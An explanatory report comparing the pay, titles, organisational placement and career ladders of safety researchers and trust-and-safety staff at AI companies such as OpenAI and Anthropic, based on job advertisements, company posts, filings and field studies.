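# Pay, prestige and career ladders of safety researchers and trust-and-safety staff at AI companies

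## Who are safety researchers and trust-and-safety staff, and what does each group do?

Companies that build AI chatbots employ two groups to keep their products from doing harm. Safety researchers are scientists and research engineers who study how a model behaves and change its behavior, mostly by changing how the company trains it. Some do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and is mainly concerned with future systems more capable than today's. Trust-and-safety staff set the rules for using the product, and they find, stop and respond to abuse once people are using it. Among them, policy staff write the rules (they are not lobbyists), while operations staff review cases, investigate users, enforce the rules and run the workflows needed to do this across millions of accounts.

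Both groups describe their work as "safety", and the work overlaps. In the podcast conversation *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, describes AI safety as making sure that models match social values and perform as intended. He links trust and safety to how people actually use AI and to what ends. This distinction is useful, but it quickly becomes unclear in real cases.

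Most of what outsiders know about these jobs at AI companies comes from the companies' announcements and job advertisements. Accounts of the history of trust and safety, and estimates of its size, come from research on social media and other online platforms.

### A chatbot and a user in crisis

When someone writes about suicide, a chatbot might agree that things are hopeless, or suggest a crisis line early on but stop doing so a hundred messages later. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published enough about this problem to show what each group does about it.

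Safety researchers start by defining the harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a process in which staff map possible harms, measure how often they occur, check their definitions with outside clinicians, retrain the model and measure again. The definitions are detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, to the features of a sensitive conversation and to good and bad replies.

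Measuring is hard because the cases are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Frazier put ChatGPT's users at 700 million the same month, which would make that about a million people a week. But a random sample of chats would contain very few of these conversations, so the company also tests its models before release on conversations chosen for their difficulty. On more than 1,000 of these about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 model complied with the taxonomy 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimated that the rate of replies that fell short dropped by 65% in live use.

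These scores depend on what the company counted as a good reply, and experts do not fully agree on that. Clinicians who rated the same responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Later work covered long conversations. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* mentions new tests that simulate extended exchanges, and *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes summaries that carry earlier warning signs forward. Clinicians advised on when the system should create a summary and how long to take it into account.

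OpenAI does not credit these steps to particular teams, but they resemble the work it advertises for safety researchers. In a mid-2026 advertisement titled *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, it sought someone to find ways to predict and measure unsafe behavior in early-stage models, choose training data that lowers later risk, and design and run experiments. The job concerns an earlier stage of training than the one that fixed the crisis replies, but the working methods are much the same.

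Even with a better model, someone has to decide which conversations a human should read, whom the company should alert when a person may be in danger, and how much it should disclose. This is policy work, and OpenAI has changed its answers within a short time. In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it sent conversations in which users planned to harm others to a small team trained on its usage policies. That team could ban accounts, and the company might refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police at that time.

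In May 2026 OpenAI added another way to respond when users talk about self-harm. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative as a contact. If an automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out first. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason but no chat transcript. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

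Human review has a statistical purpose as well as an ethical one, because without it many families would get alarming messages for nothing. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. In 100,000 messages, a hypothetical detector that caught every one of these and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would raise 50 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. OpenAI acknowledges that a system that catches a useful share of dangerous conversations will also flag some harmless ones.

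According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, and it consults mental health and behavioral experts on difficult cases. It keeps its criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether that number is high or low.

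Job advertisements show some of what this work involves from day to day. OpenAI's response team for urgent cases works around the clock. The company's *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst* posting in Singapore lists a Saturday-to-Wednesday working week with on-call duty at other hours, and warns of sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing material. The analyst resolves urgent cases and takes charge of incidents that depend on a fine point of policy or law. Other operations staff set up the processes for handling such cases. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Critical Harm Operations* describes a team that turns policy into review standards, quality checks and escalation paths.

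The Singapore analyst also looks for patterns across cases and passes them on to the people responsible for policy, detection and model behavior. If a researcher follows up on a run of similar cases, it can become a new test.

### From online marketplaces to AI companies

Trust and safety is much older than chatbots. David Sullivan, who runs an industry body called the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, described it to Frazier as the work of dealing with unwanted content and behavior on digital products, and traced it back to the bulletin boards of the 1980s and 1990s. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), a study based on workshops with 33 practitioners, dates the name to at least 1999 and lists the online marketplace eBay as an early adopter. A 1998 US copyright law pushed companies to set up formal complaint procedures. As their communities grew, many companies handled the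 resulting problems the way they already handled unhappy customers, with tickets, queues and a central department.

Social media greatly expanded trust-and-safety work. By the mid-2010s, the largest platforms had hundreds of trust-and-safety employees, with backgrounds in law, social science, engineering and law enforcement, and thousands of contractors, according to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*. A professional association followed in 2020, an academic journal in 2021 and an annual conference in 2022. The occupation still requires no formal education, training or license, according to Shulruff and Menking's *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (2026), a study based on interviews with 47 practitioners.

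The Trust & Safety Professional Association estimates that more than 100,000 people work in trust and safety worldwide. Blackwell, who cites the figure, includes policy, operations and compliance teams, along with safety-focused staff in product, research and engineering. One company can account for a large part of such a broad count. Meta reports 40,000 people in "safety and security" combined.

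Shulruff and Menking write that most trust-and-safety professionals are not content moderators, who review posts one by one and decide what stays up, although outsiders tend to picture them all that way. They add that the field extends to dating apps, marketplaces, navigation and smart-home devices. But they are talking about people whom the platforms employ. Citron and Waldman describe thousands of contractors for every few hundred employees in the mid-2010s, so a count that included outsourced reviewers might well find that most trust-and-safety workers are moderators.

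The work also shifted toward product design. Ravi Iyer, who joined Meta about eight years before the podcast, told Frazier that his team counted reports of bullying and views of hate speech and got the numbers fairly low, partly because the company had defined the problem itself. People kept reporting harms that the definitions missed, so Meta and other platforms began making design changes such as limiting how many strangers a new account can contact. OpenAI's 91% calls for the same caution because it measures replies against the company's own taxonomy.

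After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, that company and several others laid off many trust-and-safety staff. Sullivan observed that some of them now work on AI. AI companies do recruit people with this background. For the Singapore post, OpenAI looks for at least five years in trust and safety, moderation, investigations, fraud or developer risk. Much of what researchers have learned about these jobs at social platforms should therefore apply at AI companies too, because the people and the tasks are similar. An important difference is that a chatbot company can retrain the model that writes the text, while a social platform can only remove or demote what its users post, so safety researchers work on problems that a social platform would have left to its moderators.

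### Where each group sits

Many safety researchers at OpenAI work in a department called Safety Systems. In the summer of 2026, the company's safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose new title is VP of Research and Safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems, according to an internal memo reported by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this in a reply published by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, saying that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

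Operations staff sit elsewhere on the organization chart, but their exact place is less clear. OpenAI lists the Singapore job under "Trust & Safety", but it has listed other jobs on the same response team under "User Operations", including *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* in San Francisco. *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*, a Dublin posting that was online in June 2026, places OpenAI's trust-and-safety operations "within our Support organization", which reflects the field's old ties to customer service. The department may have moved over the summer, or OpenAI may use the labels loosely.

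At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, alignment researchers have a team called Alignment Science, and the trust-and-safety department is called Safeguards. The word "safeguards" also refers to the measures around a deployed model that detect or block misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) lists the department as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". The analyst works on election interference, influence campaigns and surveillance, reviews flagged content, and tells a separate policy design team where real cases have exposed gaps in the rules.

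These placements affect pay and promotion. A department usually has its own career ladder, a sequence of job levels for one kind of work, each with its own pay and promotion criteria. Managers may also treat a department, such as customer support, as a cost center, which means they run it as an expense because the accounts credit it with no revenue. OpenAI offers equity (company shares, or rights to them, given as part of pay) to both the pretraining researcher and a senior operations analyst, so equity alone does not separate the two groups.

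### Mixed roles and outsourced reviewers

Many jobs fit neither description neatly. Safeguards engineers build the automated detectors that select which conversations a reviewer sees. They train and test models, as researchers do, but to help enforce trust-and-safety rules. Anthropic's enforcement analyst works with engineers and data scientists on such detectors and must be able to query large datasets. OpenAI's listing *Strategic Risk Analyst, Behavioral & Psychological Risk* is for someone who studies how people use AI in situations such as suicidal crises and writes assessments for product, safety and policy teams. The job in OpenAI's *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* includes building AI-assisted tools, which is close to engineering, and preparing review and escalation procedures for new launches.

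Below the employed staff are outsourced workers, whom the companies' charts leave out. Firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs supply them for content moderation, data labeling and customer support. Blackwell describes the typical outsourced social media moderator as someone in a lower-wage region who reviews hundreds of items a day, often with seconds for each decision, under complex rules that keep changing. How closely this matches conditions at the AI companies' suppliers is uncertain, but suppliers are certainly part of the work there. OpenAI's Dublin analysts develop processes with vendor teams, and the company counts experience with vendor operations as an advantage for the senior post in San Francisco.

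Outsourced workers also label the examples used to train detection models. A safeguards engineer's detector may therefore depend on thousands of judgments by people who work in neither the research department nor trust and safety and are not employed by the AI company.

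## How large is the pay gap?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered trust-and-safety operations staff roughly 60% to 80% of the base salary they offered safety researchers. This estimate is based on the salary ranges in the companies' job advertisements. It excludes equity, which at these companies can be worth many times a year's salary. If researchers also receive larger equity grants, the gap in total pay is wider than the gap in salary.

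### Salaries in job advertisements

The fairest comparison is between jobs at the same company, since companies may pay differently for the same work. In July 2026, Anthropic advertised its enforcement job on election interference and surveillance at $285,000 to $330,000 a year. Its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job, which involves running experiments on the risks of powerful future models, is a reasonable match in research. Anthropic was offering $350,000 to $500,000 for that job in March 2026.

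The analyst's pay range of $285,000 to $330,000 has a midpoint of $307,500, and the researcher's range of $350,000 to $500,000 has a midpoint of $425,000. The analyst's midpoint is about 72% of the researcher's.

The gap looks a little smaller at OpenAI. In September 2026 it offered $252,000 to $335,000 for a senior operations analyst, and in June it had offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a pretraining safety researcher. The midpoint of the analyst's range, $293,500, is 79% of the researcher's, $370,000.

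Both ratios probably understate the gap, because they compare a later operations salary with an earlier research salary, and pay was rising quickly. Comparing advertisements from the same month gives lower ratios. In March 2026, Anthropic advertised its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* role at $230,000 to $270,000, with a midpoint of $250,000, or 59% of the researcher's. In June 2026, OpenAI advertised its *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* role at $189,000 to $280,000, with a midpoint of $234,500, or 63% of the researcher's.

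The jobs differ as well as the dates. For the evaluations job, Anthropic wanted a generalist from trust and safety or a related field who could test a model before and after its launch. For the election job, it wanted knowledge of influence operations, disinformation or surveillance. Extra pay for that knowledge may explain some of the difference between 59% and 72%. Seniority does not explain the lower figure at OpenAI, because the company asked for at least eight years of experience in both operations jobs.

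A larger share of policy work does not appear to change the pay. The analyst in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) decides which proof of identity the company requests from users and what evidence they need to restore a blocked account. The job involves as much rule-writing as enforcement, and Anthropic offered the same $285,000 to $330,000 for it.

At both companies, the gap is wider at the top of the pay ranges than at the bottom, which a comparison of midpoints doesn't show. At Anthropic, the election analyst's minimum is 81% of the alignment researcher's, and the maximum is 66%. At OpenAI, the senior analyst's minimum is 85% of the pretraining researcher's, and the maximum is 75%. The most Anthropic offered the analyst was $20,000 less than the least it offered the researcher. OpenAI's ranges overlap, so an analyst at the top would earn $40,000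 more than a researcher at the bottom.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Anthropic's trust-and-safety salaries in 2025 were far lower than its research salaries. The range for a *Safeguards Policy Analyst* was $170,000 to $200,000 in a listing that the job site Built In removed that May. Around June, Anthropic offered the same range on its own site for a *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being*, a child-safety job. The research range closest in date is from January 2026, when a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* job was still listed at $315,000 to $340,000.

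| Company | Operations job | Operations range | Research range | Ratio of midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Child safety | $170,000–200,000 (June 2025) | $315,000–340,000 (January 2026) | 56% |
| Anthropic | Safety evaluations | $230,000–270,000 (March 2026) | $350,000–500,000 (March 2026) | 59% |
| Anthropic | Elections and surveillance | $285,000–330,000 (July 2026) | $350,000–500,000 (March 2026) | 72% |
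| OpenAI | Advertising | $189,000–280,000 (June 2026) | $295,000–445,000 (June 2026) | 63% |
| OpenAI | Senior, general | $252,000–335,000 (September 2026) | $295,000–445,000 (June 2026) | 79% |

Anthropic's ratio of analyst to researcher pay seems to rise from 56% to 72% in about a year, but only the March 2026 comparison uses salaries from the same month. The first comparison overstates the gap because it uses a 2025 analyst salary and a 2026 researcher salary. In the last, the analyst salary is from July and the researcher salary is from March, so the gap looks too small. If the researcher midpoint rose 23% between March and July, to about $523,000, the ratio stayed at its March level of 59%. This is quite possible, since the midpoint for the same research job rose 30% between the January and March advertisements.

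Following one kind of job over time gives better evidence. The policy analyst of 2025 and the election analyst of 2026 both work on what Anthropic calls integrity and authenticity, and the company described several of their duties in the same words. The salary midpoint for this work rose 66% in about 14 months, from $185,000 to $307,500. The percentage gap between analysts and researchers has therefore probably narrowed, unless research pay also rose by two-thirds. The change in dollars is harder to determine. The difference between the research and analyst midpoints was $175,000 in March 2026, or $117,500 using the analyst's July salary.

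OpenAI's two ratios are only three months apart and concern different operations jobs, so they do not reveal a trend.

### What a posted range leaves out

A single range may cover several job levels. Anthropic tells applicants that the years of experience it requires depend on the internal level of the job. Its research range is $150,000 wide and its analyst range only $45,000, which suggests that the research advertisement takes in both fairly junior and very senior people. Comparing the midpoints then means comparing one level of analyst with an average of several levels of researcher. (The career ladders behind these levels are a separate matter.)

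A new employee's salary may fall anywhere in the range, and possibly outside it. Someone with a rival offer can bargain harder. If a researcher got the full $500,000 while an election analyst accepted the midpoint, the analyst's pay would drop from 72% of the researcher's to 62%.

Bonuses make the pay gap more uncertain. In January 2026 Anthropic told applicants for the research job that their package might include "incentive compensation" as well as equity and benefits. By March it no longer mentioned incentive compensation.

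Equity is by far the largest omission. Anthropic's final prospectus for its Nasdaq listing on November 19, 2026 gave totals for employees' options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares if the employee stays long enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied both totals by the listing price of $83 a share. The result averages about $43.9 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, before taxes and the average $2.91 a share they would pay to use their options.

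Most employees probably hold much less than this average. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If that is right, a typical employee has around $10 million, and a small group raises the average to four times that. These gains are unrealized for now. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings.

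The salary gap between analysts and researchers is small next to such sums. At $117,500 a year, it would take 85 years to add up to $10 million. How Anthropic divides its equity between the two groups matters more, but the prospectus gives only company-wide totals. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, quotes a statement that the company considers "internal parity" when it sets executive pay. The company therefore pays all seven co-founders equally, but this is not evidence that analysts and researchers receive similar grants.

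An employee's start date may affect their pay more than their job does. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) puts the workforce at fewer than 1,000 at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of today's employees joined after that. Suppose Anthropic gave two people $300,000 each in restricted stock units, one when a share was worth $3 and the other when it was worth $60. At $83 a share, the first person's 100,000 shares would be worth $8.3 million and the second person's 5,000 shares would be worth $415,000. An analyst who joined early could easily be richer than a senior researcher who joined in 2026. But if the early staff were mostly researchers, the rise in the share price has also widened the gap between researchers and analysts.

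Among people hired at the same time, the gap depends on how much larger equity grants are in higher-paid jobs. If an election analyst and an alignment researcher each earn the midpoint of their salary range and get equity worth one year's salary every year, the analyst's total pay is 72% of the researcher's, the same as for salary alone. If the researcher instead gets three times their salary in equity each year, the analyst's yearly total is $615,000 and the researcher's is $1.7 million, so the ratio falls to 36%. These grants are hypothetical, but they show how much the salary ratio could understate the gap.

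Company accounts confirm that salary is the smaller part of pay. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) calculated from the company's updated prospectus that an average employee cost $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $1.3 million a year, more than twice the highest salary Anthropic offered an alignment researcher. The average covers every role, from sales to research.

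OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and staff costs of £258 million, or about £2.3 million per employee (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a summary of a Guardian report, divides most of this into £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares. Salaries alone average about £790,000 a person, well above the top of OpenAI's posted range for a pretraining researcher in San Francisco. Either the London office is unusually senior, or OpenAI pays some people far more than it advertises, or both. The totals do not separate researchers from other staff.

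### Pay in the rest of the profession

Trust-and-safety staff at AI companies earn much more than most people who do similar work elsewhere. Payscale's *Average Trust and Safety Analyst Salary* (2026) reports average base pay of $70,480 for US trust-and-safety analysts, nine in ten of whom earn less than about $99,000. The pay midpoint for Anthropic's election analyst is more than four times that average.

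Payscale relies on salaries that workers report themselves, and other collections of this kind give different figures. *Market pay bands by role* (2026), an anonymous compilation, gives a median of $101,000 for analysts, based on 129 salaries from the job site Glassdoor. The best-paid tenth in that sample starts at $154,000, which is still below the bottom of every range that Anthropic and OpenAI offered in the table above. Some of the difference must come from location and experience, because the national figures include junior analysts in cheaper cities, while OpenAI's two jobs are in San Francisco and require eight years in the field. But location and experience seem unlikely to explain a threefold or fourfold difference.

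The Trust & Safety Professional Association's (TSPA) *2024 T&S Professionals Global Compensation Report* was the first attempt to describe the field's salaries, benefits and working conditions worldwide. More than 500 people in over 30 countries took part. This is enough for a broad baseline, but it is an average of only about 17 people per country, and they responded before AI companies raised their salaries sharply. TSPA closed a second survey in September 2026 and hopes to share findings in early to mid 2027, according to its *Global Compensation Survey for T&S Professionals*. Both surveys depend on volunteers, and the second was mainly in English, which probably leaves out many reviewers in lower-wage countries.

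A full account of the gap must include those reviewers. The access-controls analyst at Anthropic runs a queue of cases "alongside contractor support", writes the reviewers' instructions and checks the quality of their decisions. The analyst has a salary of about $300,000, but the reviewers' pay is not in Anthropic's posted ranges. Nor is the pay of outsourced data labelers and people who rate a model's answers. The supplier sets their wages, and the equity totals above cover awards to Anthropic's own employees. The gap between a safety researcher and the lowest-paid person doing safety work is therefore much larger than the 28% between Anthropic's two midpoints.

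### Why do researchers earn more?

Scarcity is the most obvious reason for the gap. Few people have designed or scaled up the training of a large model, which is the first kind of experience OpenAI looks for in its pretraining safety researcher. Those who have can also work on making models more capable, so safety teams compete for them with every other research team in the industry. Kabir notes that this competition has pushed total pay for top AI specialists above $1 million a year, and that Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Experienced trust-and-safety analysts also have many possible employers, but most pay closer to the Payscale figures. Those employers can choose from a larger pool because the occupation requires no license or set training.

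Rival offers cannot fully explain Anthropic's pay for analysts, because it offers far more than the small premium it would need to outbid a social media company. It may want an unusual mix of skills. Few people are likely to combine the subject knowledge and data skills that the election job requires with practice in writing prompts for AI-assisted review. Anthropic may also find it awkward to pay colleagues at very different rates.

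Judging by the job requirements, experience is a weaker explanation for the gap. OpenAI asks for eight or more years from its operations analysts and sets no minimum for the pretraining researcher. Anthropic asks its alignment researchers for "significant" engineering or research experience but no formal credentials beyond a bachelor's degree or its equivalent. Years of work are a crude measure, since an employer may not count the years spent on a machine learning doctorate. Still, correcting for experience might well widen the gap. An analyst with eight years of experience should perhaps be compared with a researcher near the top of the pay range, and the midpoint of OpenAI's senior analyst range is 66% of the researcher's maximum.

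Employers may also undervalue trust-and-safety work. One way to test this is to rate trust-and-safety and research jobs for skill, effort, responsibility and working conditions, then check whether equally demanding jobs pay equally. Only a rough comparison is possible from job advertisements. Anthropic's safety evaluations analyst runs tests before a launch, interprets the results, reports unexpected changes in a model's behavior and coordinates the creation of new tests. Alignment researchers also assess models before release, and they write scripts that generate test questions. Despite this overlap, the analyst job paid 59% as much as the researcher job in March 2026.

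But the duties only partly overlap. Researchers invent the methods and run large machine-learning experiments, and Anthropic interviews them in the programming language Python. For the evaluations job, it would accept someone "eager to expand" their technical skills. An employer could cite these differences to defend a considerable pay gap, but they don't establish whether the gap should be 41%.

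Undervaluation and scarcity can also affect pay at the same time. Companies commonly set salaries by checking what others pay for the same title. If social platforms have long paid too little for this work, perhaps because they treated it as a cost center, an AI company that benchmarks against them will also pay too little, even if its own managers value the work highly. The 66% rise at Anthropic suggests that the company no longer follows such benchmarks closely, if it ever did.

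### Does disturbing material earn a premium?

Anthropic's posted salaries show no sign of extra pay for trust-and-safety staff who read about abuse and violence. Economists expect unpleasant or dangerous work like this to carry extra pay, called a compensating differential, because otherwise people would choose comparable work without the drawback.

Anthropic advertised its access-controls job three days after its election job, at the same range of $285,000 to $330,000. It warned applicants for the election job that they might see violent or psychologically disturbing content and might have to respond to urgent cases on weekends and holidays. The access-controls job, which mostly concerns identity checks, carried neither warning. In 2025 the company likewise offered its child-safety analyst no more than its policy analyst, whose first assignment was integrity and authenticity. It warned applicants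 for both jobs about sexual and violent material, but child-safety work is likely to involve the worst of it.

Anthropic probably sets one pay range for each level of analyst, regardless of the material they have to review. It might also offer unadvertised compensation, such as extra leave or a bonus.

At OpenAI, the senior operations job, which warns of "sensitive or concerning content", has a pay range midpoint $59,000 above that of the advertising job, which has no such warning. But the senior job also involves leading sensitive investigations, coaching junior colleagues and working on problems across several products, any of which could explain the difference.

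*Market pay bands by role* claims that specialists in fraud or child sexual abuse material earn more than general reviewers, but cites no source. If both groups do earn a premium, employers are more likely paying for expertise than for exposure to gruesome material, because fraud investigators rarely have to look at any.

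## How do the career ladders differ?

Safety researchers can build a career on published work, and they can rise a long way without managing anyone. Trust-and-safety staff rely more on managers who have seen their work, and their most senior roles mostly involve running a team.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their career ladders, so their job advertisements and titles are the main evidence. The fullest public ladder for trust-and-safety staff comes from GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code. GitLab's trust-and-safety staff handle abuse reports and copyright complaints, which an AI company may well grade differently.

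### Getting hired

Imagine two people who joined Anthropic in 2026, a researcher in Alignment Science and an analyst in Safeguards.

Anthropic wanted the researcher to have a strong engineering or research background, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical safety work. Published papers would have helped, but the company didn't require them. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs and about half came without machine learning experience, according to *Shape how AI meets the world*, its careers page in November 2026. The company tells applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source code at the top of their résumés, and it tests technical applicants with live coding.

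The analyst job required experience in trust and safety, content operations, policy enforcement or a similar job at a technology company. Knowing SQL, the standard language for querying databases, was an advantage. Anthropic counts policy and operations among its "non-technical roles" and holds conversational interviews for them, asking applicants how they think through problems.

Safety research is easier to enter from outside the industry than trust-and-safety work. Anyone with a computer and some rented processing power can run a small experiment and publish it. Aspiring researchers can also apply for a fellowship that Anthropic runs with Constellation, an organization with a shared workspace in Berkeley. Enforcement experience is much harder to get without a job at a company that has users to protect.

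### Who is a "Member of Technical Staff"?

A safety researcher's official title is probably Member of Technical Staff. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Join the team making AI safe* told applicants that all research and engineering hires shared it. OpenAI uses the title too. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in 2023 that this was because the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a Business Insider article reposted by 1001rss.

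The title "member of technical staff" has become prestigious partly because it conceals rank, so a junior researcher can have the same title as a former executive. PYMNTS's *Workday CTO Leaves for Anthropic as AI Tools Pressure Enterprise Software* reported in April 2026 that Peter Bailis had left his job as chief technology officer of Workday, a business software company, to take the title at Anthropic. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, gave up his post as Anthropic's chief product officer for a technical staff role the same year.

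Operations and policy staff do not usually receive the title "Member of Technical Staff". Anthropic's rule on the title covered research and engineering, and it advertises its Safeguards jobs under titles such as "analyst" and "policy lead". Visa applications give some idea of who has which title at OpenAI. MyVisaJobs' *Openai, Lp*, a compilation of these applications, lists a separate "Member of Policy Staff" and "Member of Business Operations Staff", though the policy title may belong to people who deal with governments rather than those who write usage rules. In a newer compilation, Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, four of the five most common titles are versions of Member of Technical Staff, and the fifth is for sales and marketing staff.

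Visa filings are a poor guide to operations staff because they cover only foreign workers the company sponsors. Anthropic warned applicants in 2025 that it found operations roles "especially difficult" to sponsor. If OpenAI has the same problem, its analysts would rarely appear in the filings, whatever their title.

At least one person who mainly writes policy has been given a technical title. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic as a member of technical staff to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Karnofsky is best known for co-founding a large philanthropic funder, and had sat on OpenAI's board. He reported to Anthropic's chief science officer. His policy work concerned advanced AI and he was already prominent, so an analyst who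 writes rules on account bans is in a weaker position to ask for the same title.

### What counts toward promotion?

At GitLab, trust-and-safety analysts and trust-and-safety engineers climb separate ladders. The engineers build tools to detect abuse, so their closest equivalents at an AI company are safeguards engineers, not alignment researchers. GitLab's *Trust and Safety* sets these requirements:

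| Level | Analyst | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 2 years' experience; handles abuse reports and incidents | 1 year; handles incidents and helps build detection tools |
| Senior | 3 years; resolves escalated cases alone and writes procedures | 5 years; also reviews the design of tools and interviews job candidates |
| Staff | 6 years; leads the design of new workflows and trains colleagues | 10 years; leads the design and deployment of detection technology |
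| Distinguished | No published description | No published description |

An analyst can reach the staff level with four years less experience than an engineer, but a staff analyst may be in a different pay grade from a staff engineer. The duties also suggest a difference in standing. GitLab expects its senior engineers to interview candidates, while its senior analysts "assist with recruiting activities and administrative work".

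An analyst's case for promotion therefore rests on procedures, training and a smoothly run process. OpenAI similarly wants the person in its senior operations job to build "durable systems that other people can run" and to check whether the work improves quality, speed, coverage or risk. An analyst who does this well hands the system to someone else and moves on to a new problem, so a manager who arrives a year later may see a working queue without knowing who deserves the credit.

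Even a good manager would struggle to tell what caused some of these improvements. Suppose an analyst redesigns the handling of fraud reports, and fraud falls by 30% over the next three months. In the same period, the company also retrains its model and bans a large criminal network. The manager can't see what would have happened without the new process, so can't tell whether the analyst caused most of the fall or hardly any of it.

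Researchers can often make a cleaner comparison by training two models that differ in a single respect, giving both the same test and reporting the difference. The result may not matter in practice, but it is clear what they did. AI companies don't publish their criteria for promoting researchers. However, Anthropic lists contributions to papers, blog posts and talks among an alignment researcher's typical projects, so the job itself produces evidence that a promotion committee can read.

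### Taking a record to the next job

After five years, the researcher may have several papers, some public code and perhaps a technique that other people know by name, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a judge find the truth. A rival company, a university or a charity can inspect this record without asking Anthropic. The record also gives the researcher bargaining power with their current employer, which has to take outside offers seriously.

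The analyst can show outsiders much less. Case files contain private conversations and details of crimes, and a full description of a detection method would help people evade it. Some trust-and-safety staff work under aliases to avoid harassment, so even the work that outsiders can see isn't linked to their real names. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said most of her team did this. Success often means preventing an attack, which rarely makes the news, while a missed attack may lead to a lawsuit or a hearing in which outsiders examine every decision.

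The contrast is weaker for some jobs. Companies keep part of their safety research secret, and a researcher who spends years on unpublished training methods may have little more to show than an analyst. Policy staff do have public work to show, because users have to be able to read the rules. Colleen Mearn, who leads enforcement and operations in Anthropic's Safeguards department, previously created a code of conduct for YouTube's creators and ran trust-and-safety operations at the audio app Clubhouse, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*. Her biography can name the code and the subjects she covered, but it would be harder to be that specific about someone who had spent those years investigating accounts.

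One of the main ways out of an operations job is to take a similar job at another company, as Mearn did. Another is consulting, and seven of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees were consultants at the time. In both cases a new employer has to rely heavily on references and personal contacts, which favors people who already know others in the field and hurts those who left a job on bad terms.

### Can trust-and-safety staff rise without managing people?

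Many technology companies have a dual ladder, with parallel levels for managers and specialists. It exists because companies that promote people only into management lose good specialists and end up with reluctant managers. At Nokia, whose research arm is Bell Labs, a Member of Technical Staff can become a Distinguished Member of Technical Staff. IBM's highest technical distinction is IBM Fellow, and its Fellows have included five Nobel laureates and six winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

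Researchers at AI companies have a specialist ladder of this kind. Anthropic's *Join our team* listed a "Staff Research Engineer" job in April 2026, so the company still uses levels behind the shared title. Former executives now work as technical staff, which suggests that the ladder reaches senior levels.

Trust-and-safety staff have a career ladder at some companies. At GitLab, a senior analyst can either become a manager or continue to the staff and distinguished levels. The distinguished level may not be in use, since GitLab includes it in a diagram of the ladder but gives no duties or requirements for it. InterviewPal's *Meta Trust and Safety Salaries*, which relies on workers' own reports, lists trust-and-safety policy staff at Meta at levels IC5 and IC6. IC stands for "individual contributor", the usual term for an employee who manages no one.

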